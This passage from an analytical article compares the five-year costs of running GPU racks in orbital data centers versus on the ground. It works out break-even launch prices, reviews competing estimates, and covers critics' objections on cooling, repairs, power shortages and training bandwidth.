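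Finally, GPUs that fail in orbit can't be repaired. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, an average of 64 of the 72 GPUs would be working over the five years, and running them at higher power might recover about half of the lost computing. The orbital rack would then deliver about 94 percent as much computing as one on the ground. Nishball and colleagues price a service contract for the ground rack at under 2 percent of the cost of the servers.

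### Where the totals meet

The table gives the five-year costs in millions of dollars. The second-to-last row is the cost of the extra orbital capacity needed to match the ground rack's output.

| | Ground | Orbit at $1,500/kg | Orbit at $250/kg | Orbit at $50/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| Share of building, or satellite | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Electricity for the rack | 0.67 | – | – | – |
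| Cooling and electrical losses | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes, or flight operations | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Launch | – | 4.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Extra capacity to make up for failures | – | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| **Total** | **10.10** | **14.19** | **10.22** | **9.58** |

To find the break-even price, take 94.4 percent of the ground total, subtract everything in orbit except the launch, and divide by the satellite's mass:

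($9.54 million − $7.8 million − $1.0 million − $0.1 million) ÷ 3,000 kg ≈ $210 per kg

This is a small difference between large numbers, so it moves a lot when one input changes:

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even launch price |
|---|---|
| None | $210/kg |
| No GPU ever fails | $400/kg |
| Surviving GPUs recover none of the lost computing | $26/kg |
| The satellite costs $2 million | None, even if launch is free |
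| The satellite weighs 7 tons | $90/kg |
| Electricity costs 15 cents per kWh | $420/kg |
| Electricity costs 25 cents per kWh | $740/kg |
| The rack costs $8.8 million | $190/kg |

The satellite's price and mass, the failure rate and the amount of computing the survivors recover are all guesses. The price of the orbital rack is also a guess, because Nvidia has not published one for Kyber Galaxy. The ground figures are firmer because companies build and power data centers all the time.

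The totals also leave out interest. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would at first want 15 percent a year from an orbital project, compared with 10.3 percent for one on the ground. On identical chips, the difference adds about 10 percent, or $0.8 million per rack, nearly as much as the electricity bill. At those rates, the orbital rack would cost more even if SpaceX launched it for free. SpaceX might borrow more cheaply than a startup, but lenders would still want to know how long the satellites last.

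### Why mass and price matter differently

Adding a million dollars to the price of the rack hardly changes the comparison, because the buyer pays it either way. The only difference is that more of that money is lost to chip failures in orbit. An extra kilogram costs almost nothing in a building but $1,500 to launch today. At that price, cutting the rack from about 1.5 tons to half a ton saves $1.5 million, but at $250 per kilogram it saves only $250,000.

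Kessel's circuit board has little effect on either total. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, puts all the circuit boards in the standard rack at $116,730. Doubling that would add as much as launching 78 kilograms costs at today's price. The storage drives offer more room for savings, since Tom's Hardware says they add about $1 million to each rack. An orbital rack that needed fewer drives could save more than its electricity would have cost on the ground, though a ground rack doing the same work might also need fewer.

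Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found the same imbalance when he studied replacing only the computers on old satellites. *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that this reduces the cargo mass by 43 percent compared with replacing whole satellites, but reduces the cost of each calculation by only 10 percent, because the new chips and memory are so expensive. Replacing just the AI chips and keeping the old memory and network hardware makes computing 15 percent more expensive than replacing the full computer, because the old parts slow the new chips down. Struhsaker's 64 percent saving in launch mass would therefore probably cut costs by a much smaller percentage.

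### Other estimates

Turyshev concludes that orbit would cost 19 to 29 percent more than the ground even at $100 per kilogram, and that electricity would have to reach about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for the costs to match. Much of the disagreement with the calculation above probably comes from the satellite's mass per kilowatt. In an earlier paper, Turyshev (2026) uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt, while AI1 would have about 17. At that mass, he finds that building and launching the spacecraft must together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before counting operations and failures.

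Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of data center capacity costs $37.6 billion over five years on the ground with grid power, and $35.0 billion in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital total rises to $48.2 billion, partly because that scenario also assumes heavier hardware. Chips cost $25.6 billion in all three scenarios.

Nishball and colleagues are much less favorable to orbit in the short term. They calculate that an hour on one B300, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground in 2026. Their launch cost implies that a 30.5-kilowatt satellite weighs about a ton, roughly twice AI1's mass per kilowatt. They also spread the satellite's cost over five years and the cost of the building on the ground over 15. They expect orbit to cost about 30 percent more than the ground by the early 2030s and the same around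 2040.

TechTarget describes an interactive model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries that in July put the cost per gigawatt at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. The ground figure looks too low to include the chips. Leaving them out makes the ratio of orbital to ground cost much larger, even if the difference in dollars stays the same. The consulting firm BCG puts today's premium at 2.5 to 3 times and thinks orbit is unlikely ever to compete on cost.

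Google's often-quoted threshold is a launch price of $200 per kilogram. According to *The $200/kg Threshold*, Google extended SpaceX's past price declines and projected that the price would reach that level around 2035, after another 370,000 tons of launches. Google also calculated that Starship would cost less than $60 per kilogram if its main parts fly ten times. The two methods differ by years because the first assumes that SpaceX's prices keep falling at their past rate as it launches more, while the second assumes that full reuse works.

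### Power, permits and time

Musk argues that AI companies will soon run out of places to plug in their chips. He expects shortages of power, gas turbines and permits to make orbit the cheapest location within about three years. If he is right, the ground price in the table won't matter to a company that can't get a building at that price.

Nishball and colleagues calculate that the American grid's spare capacity fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025, and they project a shortfall of about 40 gigawatts by 2030. In the grid region that includes northern Virginia, a new connection takes about seven years. Forethought also cites an estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data centers by mid-2025. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Colossus site, partly to calm complaints about noise.

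Nishball and colleagues take orbital data centers seriously but think the ground has plenty of capacity left. Developers can convert bitcoin mines, which already have grid connections, or generate power on site for $15 to $20 million per megawatt. After that, they can pay for new factories to make turbines and transformers. Each step costs more than the last, and orbit becomes necessary only when all of them are exhausted. For the next few years, Nishball and colleagues expect chips to run short before data centers do, and satellites need the same chips. In their "Elon Musk scenario", ground construction peaks in 2028 while chip production keeps growing, and orbit comes close to cost parity by the early 2030s.

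Speed may be a better argument for orbital racks than price. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip startup Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX "just needs to be faster". Nishball and colleagues value having 200 megawatts ready six months early at $400 to $500 million, or $0.4 to $0.5 million per rack. That would raise the break-even launch price by about $150 per kilogram. At the higher rents SpaceX expects, the gain could be two to four times as large.

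SpaceX already builds very quickly on the ground. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it finished one building in Memphis in about five months and expects another, just across the Mississippi border, to take four. To be faster, a satellite would have to be built, wait for a rocket and reach its final orbit in less time than that. The speed argument is stronger for a company facing a seven-year wait for a grid connection, if SpaceX would sell it a satellite.

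Orbital data centers need permits too. Forethought says existing site approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration cap Starship at 145 launches a year, and estimates that those launches would carry about half a gigawatt. SpaceX would need approval from far fewer agencies than a builder on the ground, but one refusal could hold up the whole fleet.

### The critics

The links between orbit and the ground are far faster than text requires. Nishball and colleagues measured about 5,100 tokens per second on a B300, and 72 GPUs at that speed would produce about 12 megabits of text per second, less than many home internet connections carry. Rubin chips are faster and prompts can be much longer than answers, but the links have enough capacity for both. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls the rush to orbit "peak insanity". His first objection, as summarized in heise online's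 *Peak insanity*, is that the links are too slow to send data up for processing and back. This objection is much stronger for video or large scientific datasets than for text.

Ray also objects that cooling is difficult. Forethought replies that modern radiators would be only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, but they are unproven at this scale. At $250 per kilogram, radiators as heavy as the space station's would add over $8 billion per gigawatt to Forethought's estimate, or about $1.4 million for a 175-kilowatt rack, which would be enough on its own to rule out cost parity with a rack on the ground.

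Ray says companies would have to send engineers into space to make repairs, and Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* argues that there is no realistic way to resupply a large facility or keep it running reliably. Companies could launch spares instead, but that is expensive when the spares are Rubin GPUs. Forethought assumes a 9 percent annual loss, nearly twice the rate in the table, and at that rate there might be no break-even price.

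Ray's most persuasive objection is that companies have better options on Earth, such as Iceland, the Arctic, the Saudi desert and underwater data centers. Tomaswick adds that even California, where industrial power costs about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, would be cheaper than orbit on Turyshev's figures. Musk could answer that remote sites also need scarce turbines and transformers. But Forethought's cheapest ground option, at $36.8 billion per gigawatt, uses on-site solar panels with gas backup and avoids the grid queue. It is hard to see why a company would choose orbit before trying that.

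OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called orbital data centers "ridiculous" under present conditions, according to IBM. His company competes with SpaceX's AI business. Ray concedes that a large fall in launch prices would suggest he himself was partly wrong, but he thinks the other problems would remain. The consulting firm Bain thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. That is compatible with Altman's claim about present conditions, but not with Gartner's view, quoted by IBM, that practical uses are "decades" away.

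### Which work suits orbit

Processing satellite data in orbit is the easiest use to justify, and Ray and Turyshev both accept the case for it. It saves time and radio capacity, so it can be worthwhile even if computing costs more than in a ground data center. However, the market is small compared with that for chatbots.

Inference also fits well if one satellite can hold the whole model. Each request then doesn't depend on other satellites, and a user would notice little difference. Nishball and colleagues estimate that passing data between satellites can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way. This delay is fine for a written answer but less suitable for a voice conversation.

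Training a large model is much harder because thousands of racks have to work together. In the usual method, each rack has a copy of the model and uses a different batch of text to calculate changes to the weights. After every step, the racks average these changes, and none can continue until this is done.

Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites training a model with a trillion weights. At 12 bytes per weight, each step has to move about 12 terabytes between the two halves of the system. With a million tokens per step, the calculations take about 3 milliseconds. The ground network, at 28,800 terabytes per second, can move the data in less than half a millisecond. Satellites with Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers manage only 2.25 terabytes per second if they fly in a flat grid, or 10 in a cube:

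12 TB ÷ 10 TB/s = 1.2 seconds

12 TB ÷ 2.25 TB/s ≈ 5.3 seconds

The chips would spend nearly all their time waiting, and each step would take hundreds of times as long. Google has proposed links 100 times faster for satellites flying close together, which would cut the wait to between 12 and 53 milliseconds. Larger batches would also help, because the racks would do more work between exchanges. Even so, van Berkel thinks ten years is optimistic for training the largest models cost-effectively in orbit. A single Starmind satellite could still adapt a smaller model to a particular task, since its 72 GPUs all share NVLink.
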